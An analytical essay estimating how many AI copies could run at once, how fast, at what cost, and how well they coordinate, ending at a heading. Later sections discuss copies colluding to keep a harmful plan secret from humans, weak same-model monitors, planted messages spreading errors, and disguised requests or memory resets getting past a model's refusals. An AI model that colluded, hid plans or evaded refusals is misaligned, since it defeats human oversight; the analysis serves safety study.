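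In the time that training took, the same chips could therefore generate about

6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens. If training took T seconds and each copy generates s tokens a second, the number of copies that can run at once is

n = 3D / (T × s).

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough for 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, or 52,000 copies at 100. The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model takes more computation to run but also needed more chips to train in the same time.

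*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that compares such estimates, describes a similar calculation by the researcher Tom Davidson. He assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies that its chips could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At roughly 10¹² operations per token, those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. (The post says that training takes 2ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but Davidson's figure of 500 billion parameters requires 6ND.) He expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, because he assumed that OpenAI would use ten times as much training data for each new model.

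In practice, a training cluster would run fewer copies than the formula gives. Chips stay busy during training because they can process long stretches of text at once, but when they generate text they produce one token after another and spend much of their time waiting for data. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes that chips reach only 5–30% of their theoretical maximum when generating text. If they reached 40% during training, the estimate of 520,000 copies would fall to between 65,000 and 390,000.

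Agents also cost more to run than chatbots because they build up long working contexts. For every new token, the model reads a stored record of everything in the context, including files and its own earlier reasoning. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that the arithmetic and memory traffic for this both grow in proportion to the length of the context. Copies that share one set of parameters still need separate records if they have read different things. Some designs ease this problem. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, compresses the record, but then needs about four times as much arithmetic to read it.

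The factor of three also does not hold if training consists largely of generation. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing what works. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift of computing power from initial training on text towards running models, and some of that running may happen during training. If a training run consisted almost entirely of such attempts, the chips could afterwards generate about as many tokens as they had during training, rather than three times as many. But the estimate would then not need a correction for idle chips, because the developer would already have been running a fleet of that size.

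A company may own far more chips than one training run uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in 2025 and devoted about 44% of it to running models. Epoch's central estimate of the output was 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second, which is more than forty times the output in the example above. That would be enough for 2.2 million copies running at 100 tokens a second each.

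### Speed or numbers

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. If a model has 70 billion one-byte parameters, reading them all takes about 21 milliseconds, so no copy can generate more than about 47 tokens a second. But the chip can use each parameter it fetches for many copies before fetching the next, which engineers call batching.

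With short contexts and a single chip, Erdil gives the time per token as

max( pN/B , 2Nb/C ),

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the number of bytes the chip can read each second, b the number of copies in the batch and C the number of operations the chip can perform each second. The first term is the time for fetching and the second is the time for arithmetic. They are equal when b = pC/2B, which is about 300 copies on an H100. Up to that point, extra copies cost almost nothing. Beyond it the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each.

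To run copies faster, an operator can split the model across several chips so that each fetches only a share of the parameters. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, which takes longer as chips are added. Past a certain point, adding chips makes each copy slower, so a given model on given hardware has a maximum speed, however much the operator spends.

Running copies near this maximum speed takes far more chips per copy. In Erdil's calculations for DeepSeek-V3, the fastest arrangement uses 14 H100s to run a single copy at 215 tokens a second. A slower arrangement uses 54 H100s to run 247 copies at 116 tokens a second each. Per chip, the slower arrangement runs 64 times as many copies at slightly more than half the speed, so it generates about 35 times as much text. A developer could therefore run close to the maximum number of copies or run copies close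 to the maximum speed, but not both at once.

These figures are theoretical and the chip is no longer the newest, but a simpler version of the same calculation roughly matched real services. In 2024 the fastest provider on Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, at about 150 tokens a second. Erdil also considers speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This can roughly double the speed of a very large model at the same cost per token.

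Making copies run faster has been harder than running more of them. Erdil finds that, as a rule of thumb, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger runs about three times slower. Across the three generations of Nvidia chips he compares, each new generation raised the speed available at a fixed cost by only about 25%. Specialised chips from other companies may do better.

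### How fast is a copy in human terms?

People do not produce tokens at one definite rate, so dividing a copy's tokens per second by a person's does not give a single figure for its speed. *Counting AGIs* and Epoch AI between them offer several yardsticks, and the number of people that 5.2 million tokens a second would match depends heavily on which we choose.

| Human activity | Tokens a second | People matched by 5.2 million tokens a second |
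|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.2 | 4.5 million |
| Inner monologue | 1.7 | 3.1 million |
| Reading | 5.3 | 990,000 |
| Thinking, at 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 620,000 |
| Writing, thinking and speaking combined | 13.3 | 390,000 |

A bigger problem is that a model may need many more tokens than a person for the same job, or many fewer. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, using software tasks that it has also timed with people. On these tasks, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that took a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, a copy would take between 17 minutes and 2 hours 47 minutes, so it could be anywhere from three and a half times faster than the person to nearly three times slower. It would be twelve times faster by the "thinking" yardstick in the table. For translation, however, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than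 a person would need by the same yardstick.

A new model can also do the same work in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. If both generated tokens at the same rate, the newer model would finish in less than an eighth of the time.

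*Counting AGIs* supposes that an inefficient model might need up to ten thousand times as many tokens as a person. At that upper limit, one of the post's estimates for 2030 falls from about 50 million human equivalents to about 5,000. The original estimate is therefore nearly meaningless unless someone has measured how many tokens the model needs for the work in question.

### What the published estimates count

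Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, described earlier, come from very different assumptions. In the footnotes to his 2022 post on Cold Takes, he supposes that a developer spends 10³⁰ operations on training and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. That much computation would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. In the example with 15 trillion training tokens, the computation used for training would run one copy at 10 tokens a second for only about 140,000 years. The developer would have to train the model on about 33 quadrillion tokens to match Karnofsky's 10¹⁶ seconds at that speed. His figure is now mainly of historical interest, because he was forecasting a hypothetical system before ChatGPT existed.

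In a note on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025, but they don't explain how they got this number. It is about a tenth of the 2.2 million copies that Epoch AI's token estimate implies if each copy runs at 100 tokens a second, which gives some idea of how uncertain both numbers are.

Epoch AI itself counts "digital workers" rather than copies. A digital worker does as much in a day as a person does in eight hours, on tasks that AI can already perform. If a person gets through 240,000 tokens in a working day, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens are worth about 80 million workers. If we go by METR's tasks instead, the answer is between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An alternative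 method divides OpenAI's computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain, which gives only about 100,000. (The post calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by its own figures the gap is about 70.)

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, is more sceptical about how much such numbers matter. Milkweed calculates that an H100 does two hours of expert work in an hour, again only on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2024 would have done the work of 8 million people at any moment, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. Epoch AI's median works out at nearly five hours of human work for each hour that an H100 runs, so the two estimates are closer than they look. They differ mainly because Milkweed compares the result with the world's workforce, while Epoch AI compares it with a single organisation.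 Seven million workers would be less than 1% of the world's knowledge workers, but Epoch AI points out that the world's largest employer has 2.1 million.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an article on a personal website, estimates 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. The figure is close to Epoch AI's median only by coincidence, because Epoch AI's covers a single company. The article assumes that each worker generates 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 a second. One of its methods is to calculate how many such workers the industry's annual revenue of roughly $90 billion would pay for, so that method measures what customers currently buy rather than what the chips could do in an emergency.

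Amodei's country of geniuses would have millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The number is plausible. A million copies at 100 tokens a second would need 100 million tokens a second, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. The speed is more doubtful. Amodei justifies it in a footnote to his 2024 essay, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, by noting that AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, but we can't infer from this how fast they would finish work. If an hour of human work takes a copy 100,000 tokens, the copy must generate about 280 tokens a second to work ten times faster than a person, and about 2,800 to work a hundred times faster. Erdil's limits for large models on H100s are around 100 to 200 tokens a second. A future model could reach those speeds by using far fewer tokens per task, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath.

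### How quickly the number grows

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiply a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing power available for running models by a tenfold increase in how efficiently the models run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows only about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold improvement in chips, a 2.5-fold increase in investment and a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, then round down.

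Genewein and colleagues therefore assume faster growth in hardware (3.75-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold), and the disagreement is entirely about efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their tenfold gain mainly on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better-performing model cost about $0.04. However, stronger competition can also lower prices without letting anyone run more copies on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, but estimate that the computation it requires falls at least fourfold a year.

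MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a theoretical argument for their estimate that the number of copies grows 25-fold a year, but the argument does not support that figure. They write that effective training compute grows tenfold a year, and that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model of the same ability. Their footnote, however, implies that effective training compute must quadruple to halve the cost. If so, a tenfold increase makes models only about three times cheaper to run, and the number of copies grows about 8-fold a year. Tenfold growth therefore seems a safer estimate than 25-fold.

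All these rates apply to copies whose ability stays the same. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would turn every copy running today into ten billion, each only as capable as today's model. The number of copies of each new frontier model will grow more slowly if developers use some of the gains to make models larger or have them reason for longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects efficiency gains to slow as limits on electricity and chips restrict the growth of training runs, unless AI systems start to speed up AI research.

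### Running costs and paying customers

An operator with enough chips for a large fleet may still find it too expensive to run. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) uses data from METR to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (OpenAI's o3), compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 on tasks that take two hours. o3 cost $350 an hour on its longest tasks, which it failed half the time.

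Replacing a million engineers round the clock for a year would cost about $3.5 billion at $0.40 an hour and more than $1 trillion at $120. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. He also considered only a handful of models, so his evidence that hourly costs are rising is suggestive at best.

*On economics of A(S)I agents*, a forum post that builds on Ord's work, gives a reason to expect an agent's costs to rise faster than the length of its tasks. If an agent completes a two-hour task half the time, and its risk of a fatal mistake stays constant from hour to hour, it will complete an eight-hour task only one time in sixteen. The operator must then pay for sixteen long attempts, on average, to get one success, instead of two short ones, so a success costs 32 times as much. A human would charge four times as much. The post notes that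 the increase is less steep under a different model of how agents fail, and argues that for complex tasks the main cost is people's time checking the results, not computing power.

In reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that these costs are temporary. Every model he examined was at the frontier when it came out, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In the FrontierMath example, it fell about threefold in eight months. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Epoch AI grants that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them and can be less reliable on other tasks.

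Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different times after a capability first appears. When a model can first do something difficult, only a few copies may be affordable. A year later, a budget that originally paid for 1,000 copies would pay for 5,000 to 10,000. This weakens the assumption that a huge fleet will exist as soon as one capable copy does, though less so if the operator is a government, which might pay far more than an engineer's wage for something it badly wanted.

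More spending does not always buy proportionally more work. Using figures that OpenAI released in 2026, the technology investor Tunguz calculates that a 40-fold increase in spending on computing power brought only three times as many hours of work. More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

Most of a company's chips are also busy already. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers includes all the computing power OpenAI was using to answer about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so the company could assign them all to one project only if it stopped serving customers. Diverting chips from training would interrupt work on the next model, and copies doing AI research would compete with their own experiments for computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how five leading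 developers divide their computing power between research, training and running models, which should make it easier to judge how much they could redirect.

A developer could also rent more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) finds that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the frontier labs, probably by smaller language-model companies, image generators and systems that recommend products or videos. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that a company whose copies could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for this capacity, because it could turn computing power directly into revenue. That seems right, but a company whose copies could do only some remote jobs would have less to bid with.

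### Waiting for the rest of the world

A fast copy still has to wait for things that happen at their usual speed. A program's tests may take an hour to run, a cell culture may need a week to grow, and a manager may not reply until Monday. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, which reportedly helped delay the first COVID vaccines. They therefore expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or experimental particle physics.

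Even a little waiting can cancel most of the benefit of speed. Suppose a fraction w of the time a person spends on a job is waiting that nobody can shorten, and a copy does the rest k times faster. The whole job then goes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

times faster. If a fifth of the job is waiting, a copy that thinks ten times faster than a person finishes about 3.6 times sooner. One that thinks a hundred times faster finishes only 4.8 times sooner, and even an infinitely fast copy could not do better than five.

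Extra copies can reduce waiting by running experiments in parallel. If a project needs ten separate cell cultures that each take a week, and the laboratory has room for all of them, ten copies can run them in the same week. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the project takes ten weeks however many copies there are. Copies can still work through the night, which gives them three times the hours of a person who works eight hours a day.

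For work with this much waiting, an operator should usually get more done by using its chips to run more copies than by running faster ones. In Erdil's example, nearly doubling the speed of each copy of DeepSeek-V3 meant running one sixty-fourth as many copies per chip. If waiting made up a fifth of the time a person would take to do the job, and the copies already worked ten times faster than a person, that speedup would shorten the job by less than a fifth. Faster copies might be the better choice for a long chain of reasoning that couldn't be split between copies and involved no waiting.

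## Would copies of one model work together better than people do?

The danger from a million AI copies depends on how well they work together as well as on the chips that run them, because copies that cannot share a job are only separate workers. Karnofsky asks his readers to suppose that the copies coordinate, and Amodei says only that his geniuses could collaborate much as people do. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like*, arguing that a company made up entirely of AI systems, from the most junior worker to the chief executive, would coordinate far better than any human company can. He assumes that each system can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

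### Where human organisations lose time and knowledge

Patel's main example is Google, which he describes as having 200,000 employees. If its chief executive spent one minute a year on each of them, this would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Instead, the chief executive reads reports that managers have filtered and condensed. If each manager supervises eight people, a company of this size needs six levels below the top. Bad news from the lowest level then has to go through five managers, any of whom may prefer not to pass it on. This is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which employees' own aims, such as a promotion or a quiet week, can conflict with what the owners want.

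People also pass on knowledge slowly. A new employee may need years to learn a job, and takes much of that knowledge with them when they leave. Patel points out that top achievers in many fields are getting older, perhaps because it takes longer to learn what their predecessors found out. He also quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made up of people, who can't be copied.

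These problems limit how large a company can usefully become. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because it would cost too much to rehire all the staff and rent a new office every morning. The cheaper it is to organise work internally, the larger firms grow. If copies made internal communication much cheaper, we should expect much larger organisations. Patel adds that a very large organisation's plans might stop matching reality, because they need to be checked against some outside measure of success, such as profit and loss.

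### What copying changes

Copying a trained worker is the least speculative of the advantages, since computers can already duplicate a program and its memory state. Patel extends the idea to whole teams. If an AI designer, engineer and salesperson have learned to work well together, an operator could copy all three, including their memories of each other, and have a thousand such teams work on different products. Google could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, which would judge every product by the same standards.

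Copies might also learn from each other's experience. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI system can store everything it has seen and done, and that other systems can replay the record. If copies have identical parameters, each can also calculate how its parameters should change based on its own experience, and all of them can then adopt the average of these changes, which is unlike anything humans can do.

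But replaying someone else's experience is not always enough to learn from it, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a copy studies the records of a doctor whose patients usually recovered after taking a certain drug. It can't tell whether the drug worked or the doctor gave it only to patients who already looked fairly healthy. To find out, it may have to make some treatment decisions itself.

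Patel's boldest idea is merging, in which a central AI system would send out smaller, specialised versions of itself and absorb what they learned through written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or changes to its own parameters. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But in a footnote he gives a reason for AI systems to keep communicating in discrete tokens, though not necessarily in a human language: the sender has to compress information into an insight. Genewein and colleagues report a similar argument by Neil Lawrence, who thinks that people form deep models of the world partly because they can say so little at a time. An AI system that can send everything it has seen may therefore have less need to work out what matters.

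A manager who could attend to every worker would remove another source of delay. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might, almost literally, talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers. It would probably still need a few. If 200,000 workers each send a daily report of 500 tokens, the manager has 100 million tokens to read, and a context window of a million tokens would hold one report in a hundred. The operator could have other copies summarise the reports, which would again filter what reaches the manager, or run a hundred copies of the manager, which would then have to reconcile their conclusions. Even so, a hundred copies of one manager would probably agree more easily than a hundred human vice-presidents.

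Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) compares a group of AI systems with a single system that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group. He observes that a group's rules can help it solve problems, as when a debate's format helps expose a bad argument. A group of AIs could redesign its own rules, which is much easier than redesigning a brain. But the parts of a single mind develop together and fit together better. Ngo thinks that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. So copies might organise themselves better than people do and still be much less capable than one larger mind.

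### Copies that make the same mistakes

Organisations catch errors by having several people check the same work. This works best when those people make different mistakes, but copies of one model often make the same ones.

Suppose a fleet has to decide whether a program is safe to run. Each copy judges correctly 80% of the time, and the majority decides. If the copies err independently, three of them reach the wrong decision only when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability

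3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The error rate has fallen from 20% to 10.4%. It would be 1.2% with eleven copies and less than one in ten billion with 101.

Now suppose that something affects all the copies at once, such as a misleading comment in the program. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each agent's judgement as a mixture of a shared factor and individual luck. The correlation ρ gives the weight of the shared factor, from 0 (none) to 1 (the agents always err together). As the committee grows, the luck cancels out but the shared factor remains. Whenever that factor is bad enough to push each agent's chance of being right below one half, a large majority will be wrong. For agents that are right with probability p, the error rate of an unlimited committee is therefore

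Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To estimate ρ, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was right, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a popular misconception. When the same model answered a question several times, with some randomness in its output, the correlation averaged 0.84, and the median was 1.00. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. Putting these averages into the formula gives the last two rows below.

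| Who votes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| One agent | 20% |
| Three agents with independent errors | 10.4% |
| Eleven agents with independent errors | 1.2% |
| Unlimited agents from different model families (ρ = 0.6) | 13.9% |
| Unlimited copies of one model (ρ = 0.84) | 17.9% |

On these assumptions, three independent reviewers would do better than a million copies of one model. This weakness also appears directly in Li and Hai's data, where taking the majority of three answers from one model hardly improved its decisions. The exact floor depends on the bell-curve model. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of solvers become reliable, shows that the floor disappears if the shared factor makes agents less reliable but never pushes them below even odds. The correlation then only slows the improvement.

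The copies in Li and Hai's experiment also all read the same question and instructions. Copies in a real organisation would work from different documents, so their errors might vary more.

People make correlated mistakes too, since they read the same newspapers and attend the same universities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) allows a rough comparison. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1–0.3. A standard statistical formula converts N correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

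N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. A huge crowd of people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is worth five independent forecasters. A huge crowd of AI systems at 0.77 is worth 1.3, and those three models came from different companies. GPT-4o is old by now, but there is little reason to expect newer models to differ more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. (Some of this agreement may come from questions where the official answer is mistaken.)

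Correlated errors also weaken supervision. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. They found that the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The markers overrated models from their own company even more. A manager that is a copy of its workers would tend to approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

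The problem is much smaller when something other than another copy can check the work. A computer can run a program to see whether it crashes, and an automatic proof checker will reject an invalid proof however many copies accept it. Similar copies still waste effort by failing in the same way, but the check catches their errors. A fleet should therefore compare best with a human organisation on work that has an easy and reliable test.

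### How false beliefs spread

When copies of a model discuss a question, they can lose the disagreement they began with. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer questions, read each other's answers, and revise their own twice. On difficult arithmetic problems, thirty copies ended up with about as much variety in their answers as 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six when each copy reread only its own answer.

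Their explanation is conformity. Suppose that each time a dissenting copy reads an answer that matches the most common one, it has a small chance α of adopting it. If each copy reads k others in each of τ rounds, the fraction of the original disagreement that remains is roughly

(1 − α)^(kτ).

If α is only 5%, thirty copies that all read each other twice would keep about 5% of their disagreement. High-bandwidth communication lets a copy read more colleagues, so it also makes the group conform faster.

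Conformity is useful when the common answer is right. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that copies switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, though the final vote was about as accurate when each copy revised its answers alone. Their measure of variety counts agreement on correct answers as redundancy, which makes an accurate team look worse than it is. However, they found a similar ceiling when they measured only whether copies were right or wrong together. Mixing three families of models helped a little, raising the ceiling on one test of hard multiple-choice questions from about 1.2 independent agents to 1.9.

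A fleet with a shared memory could spread a false belief without discussion. If one copy misreads a contract and records the wrong deadline, every copy that consults the record will plan around it. Somebody might also plant the error, and a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive many of the others. Genewein and colleagues list such "persuasion cascades" among the problems that designers of large AI groups still have to solve. Slow communication gives human organisations some accidental protection, because a mistake in one office may take weeks to reach the next.

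### Specialising and learning on the job

Human groups gain from specialisation as well as from having more people. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether identical models can gain in the same way. An operator can tell one copy to act as a lawyer and another as an engineer, which may usefully direct their attention to different things, but both copies still have the same knowledge of law and engineering.

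Patel expects developers to train specialists, such as a data-centre operator that understands every component in the building. Developers could spend heavily on training each specialist because the cost would be spread across thousands of copies. But specialists with different parameters lose some of the benefits of being copies. They can't simply average what they have learned, and a chip can't serve them together as efficiently as it serves copies of one model. Greater differences between members help them correct each other's mistakes but make it harder for them to share experience directly.

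Present models are weak at learning on the job because their parameters normally stay fixed after training. According to Genewein and colleagues, many researchers think that human-level AI will require models that keep learning. For now, if a copy spends a week with an unfamiliar program, what it learns is mostly kept in its working context or in notes. The operator can duplicate this copy, but combining what it learned with what another copy learned from a different program is much harder. The operator can put both sets of notes together, but they will omit whatever the copies did not write down. The merging Patel describes assumes a solution to this problem.

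Developers can also retrain the model on records of what its copies did, but when the copies worked as a team, developers have to work out which ones deserve the credit. Ngo describes a difficulty from earlier research on training agents together. When one agent begins to practise a new skill, it may get in the others' way, so the group does worse for a while. Training then teaches the agent to stop practising the skill. Developers who had trained their model only on individual tasks might find it hard to turn its copies into a good team.

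### When a group counts as one agent

Patel argues that a company made of AI copies would have no principal-agent problem among its workers. He is probably right that some familiar conflicts would disappear, because copies have no careers to protect. But a copy's goals depend on its instructions as well as its parameters. If an operator tells one copy to get the lowest price and another to get the highest, they will bargain against each other even though they are the same model. A company that rewards one department for speed and another for caution could see the same conflicts between AI departments as it did between human ones. Patel also expects a worse conflict between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

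Copies with identical aims can still be rivals. If every copy wants the company to succeed, they all want the same outcome, but if every copy wants itself to keep running, they compete for the same chips. A reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives* distinguishes nine degrees of similarity between AI systems, from exact duplicates at the same moment to models with different designs. Most copies in a fleet would fall near the middle of this scale, with the same parameters but no shared memories. Ngo expects a group whose members have different goals to pursue any one goal less single-mindedly than an equally intelligent individual would. He adds that competition between the members could still push the group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

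Whether the group as a whole has a goal is a separate question. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. For example, three copies might have to decide whether to release a program, and the rule is to release it if it is both fast enough and secure enough. The first copy thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only fast enough, and the third thinks it is only secure enough. Two of the three believe it is fast enough and two believe it is secure enough, but two oppose release. To be consistent, the group needs a procedure that will sometimes commit it to a view most of its members reject.

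*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* uses a less demanding test, which ignores what the members think about each other. A group counts as one agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal, including when something about its members changes. One example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. Together they behave like an agent that aims at reward, although neither part does so by itself.

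The paper also tests the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted its median vote, this method had 89% less prediction error than assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the method's predictions were 9% worse than that baseline. The citizens disagreed in both cases, so the decision rule determined whether their country behaved like an agent. By the same reasoning, copies of one model are not automatically a single agent, and a varied group could become one with the right procedures.

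### Obedience and agreement

People can use a fleet of copies to cause harm even if the copies do not share an aim. A criminal group could have one copy search a program for flaws, another write a tool to exploit them, and a third translate messages, without telling any of them what the others are doing. The group supplies the goal and corrects mistakes, so each copy only has to follow its instructions. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and because copies are so alike, a model that refuses reliably will do so in every copy. For the same reason, a disguised request that gets past one copy may get past thousands. If a copy does flag the task as possibly harmful, whoever runs it can restore its memory to an earlier state and describe the task differently.

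Danger from the AI's own aims requires much more, because the copies, like those in Karnofsky's scenario, would have to agree on a plan and keep it secret. Suppose that 10,000 copies know of such a plan and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it to a human. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. If they all decide alike, it is 99.9%. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since their contexts differ.

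The similarity that makes copies poor reviewers of each other's work could therefore make them better at keeping a secret. An operator would gain little warning by adding another copy of the same model as a monitor. A model from a different company might work better, although Li and Hai found that such models also share many errors. Their figures come from checking facts, solutions and programs, so we can't infer how similarly two models would decide whether to report a plan.

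## What happens when more agents are put on one task?

However well copies cooperate, they can share a job only if it can be divided into parts. A thousand agents can check a thousand files at once, but only one at a time can work on a long proof in which every line depends on the line before. Most real projects fall between these two cases. The benefit of using many agents therefore depends on how much of a project they can do in parallel and how much effort they spend keeping the parts consistent.

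### Amdahl's law and Brooks's law

Computer engineers met this problem when they began to build machines with many processors. Suppose one agent would finish a job in one unit of time, and n agents can split a share p of the work evenly between them. The split part then takes p/n, while the rest still takes 1 − p. Amdahl's law gives the resulting speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If agents can split nine-tenths of the work, ten agents finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish about 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents could make the work ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes just as long. If they can split 99% of the work, a thousand agents finish about 91 times as fast as one. An operator who already has a thousand agents would therefore gain far more from finding a way to divide the remaining tenth than from renting more chips.

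Faster copies multiply either figure, because they also speed up the work that isn't divided among them. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person and the job involves no waiting, the thousand agents finish 99 or 910 times as fast as one person would.

Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it assumes that agents can divide the work and reassemble it at no cost. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Takuya Oikawa (及川, 2026), in *マルチエージェントは「チーム」になれるのか*, a Japanese column that asks whether AI agents can become a team, sets out Brooks's reasons. Existing staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers. Some tasks don't divide at all, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month. And a group of n people contains

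n(n − 1)/2

pairs who may need to talk to each other. Six people make 15 pairs and twelve make 66. A thousand would make almost half a million.

An operator can avoid teaching new agents about a project by copying one that already knows it. Adding copies doesn't speed up the tasks that can't be divided, which make up the 1 − p in Amdahl's law. How much communication the copies add depends on how many pairs of agents have to talk to each other.

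A small extension of Amdahl's law shows how much difference this makes. Suppose agents can split 99% of a job, but keeping up with each colleague costs every agent a fraction c of the time the whole job would take one agent. The time they need, compared with one agent, is

(1 − p) + p/n + c(n − 1).

If c is a thousandth, the best team has about 31 agents and finishes 14 times faster than one agent. A thousand agents who all keep up with each other take slightly longer than one agent would alone, which is an extreme form of Brooks's law. But if each of the thousand has to keep up with only ten others, they finish about 48 times faster than one agent. Managers, departments and written plans reduce the number of colleagues each worker has to follow, but they also filter information.

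Oikawa expects agents to repeat the mistakes of human teams. He imagines a company where one agent summarises meetings, another answers common questions in writing and a third updates the internal wiki. The wiki agent overwrites a page with old information, the summarising agent takes it for the latest version, and an employee ends up checking everything. He also cites a survey by Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering data, which covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes into their software, but their review time rose by 91%. Review, which AI had not sped up, became the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

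### Tests with small teams

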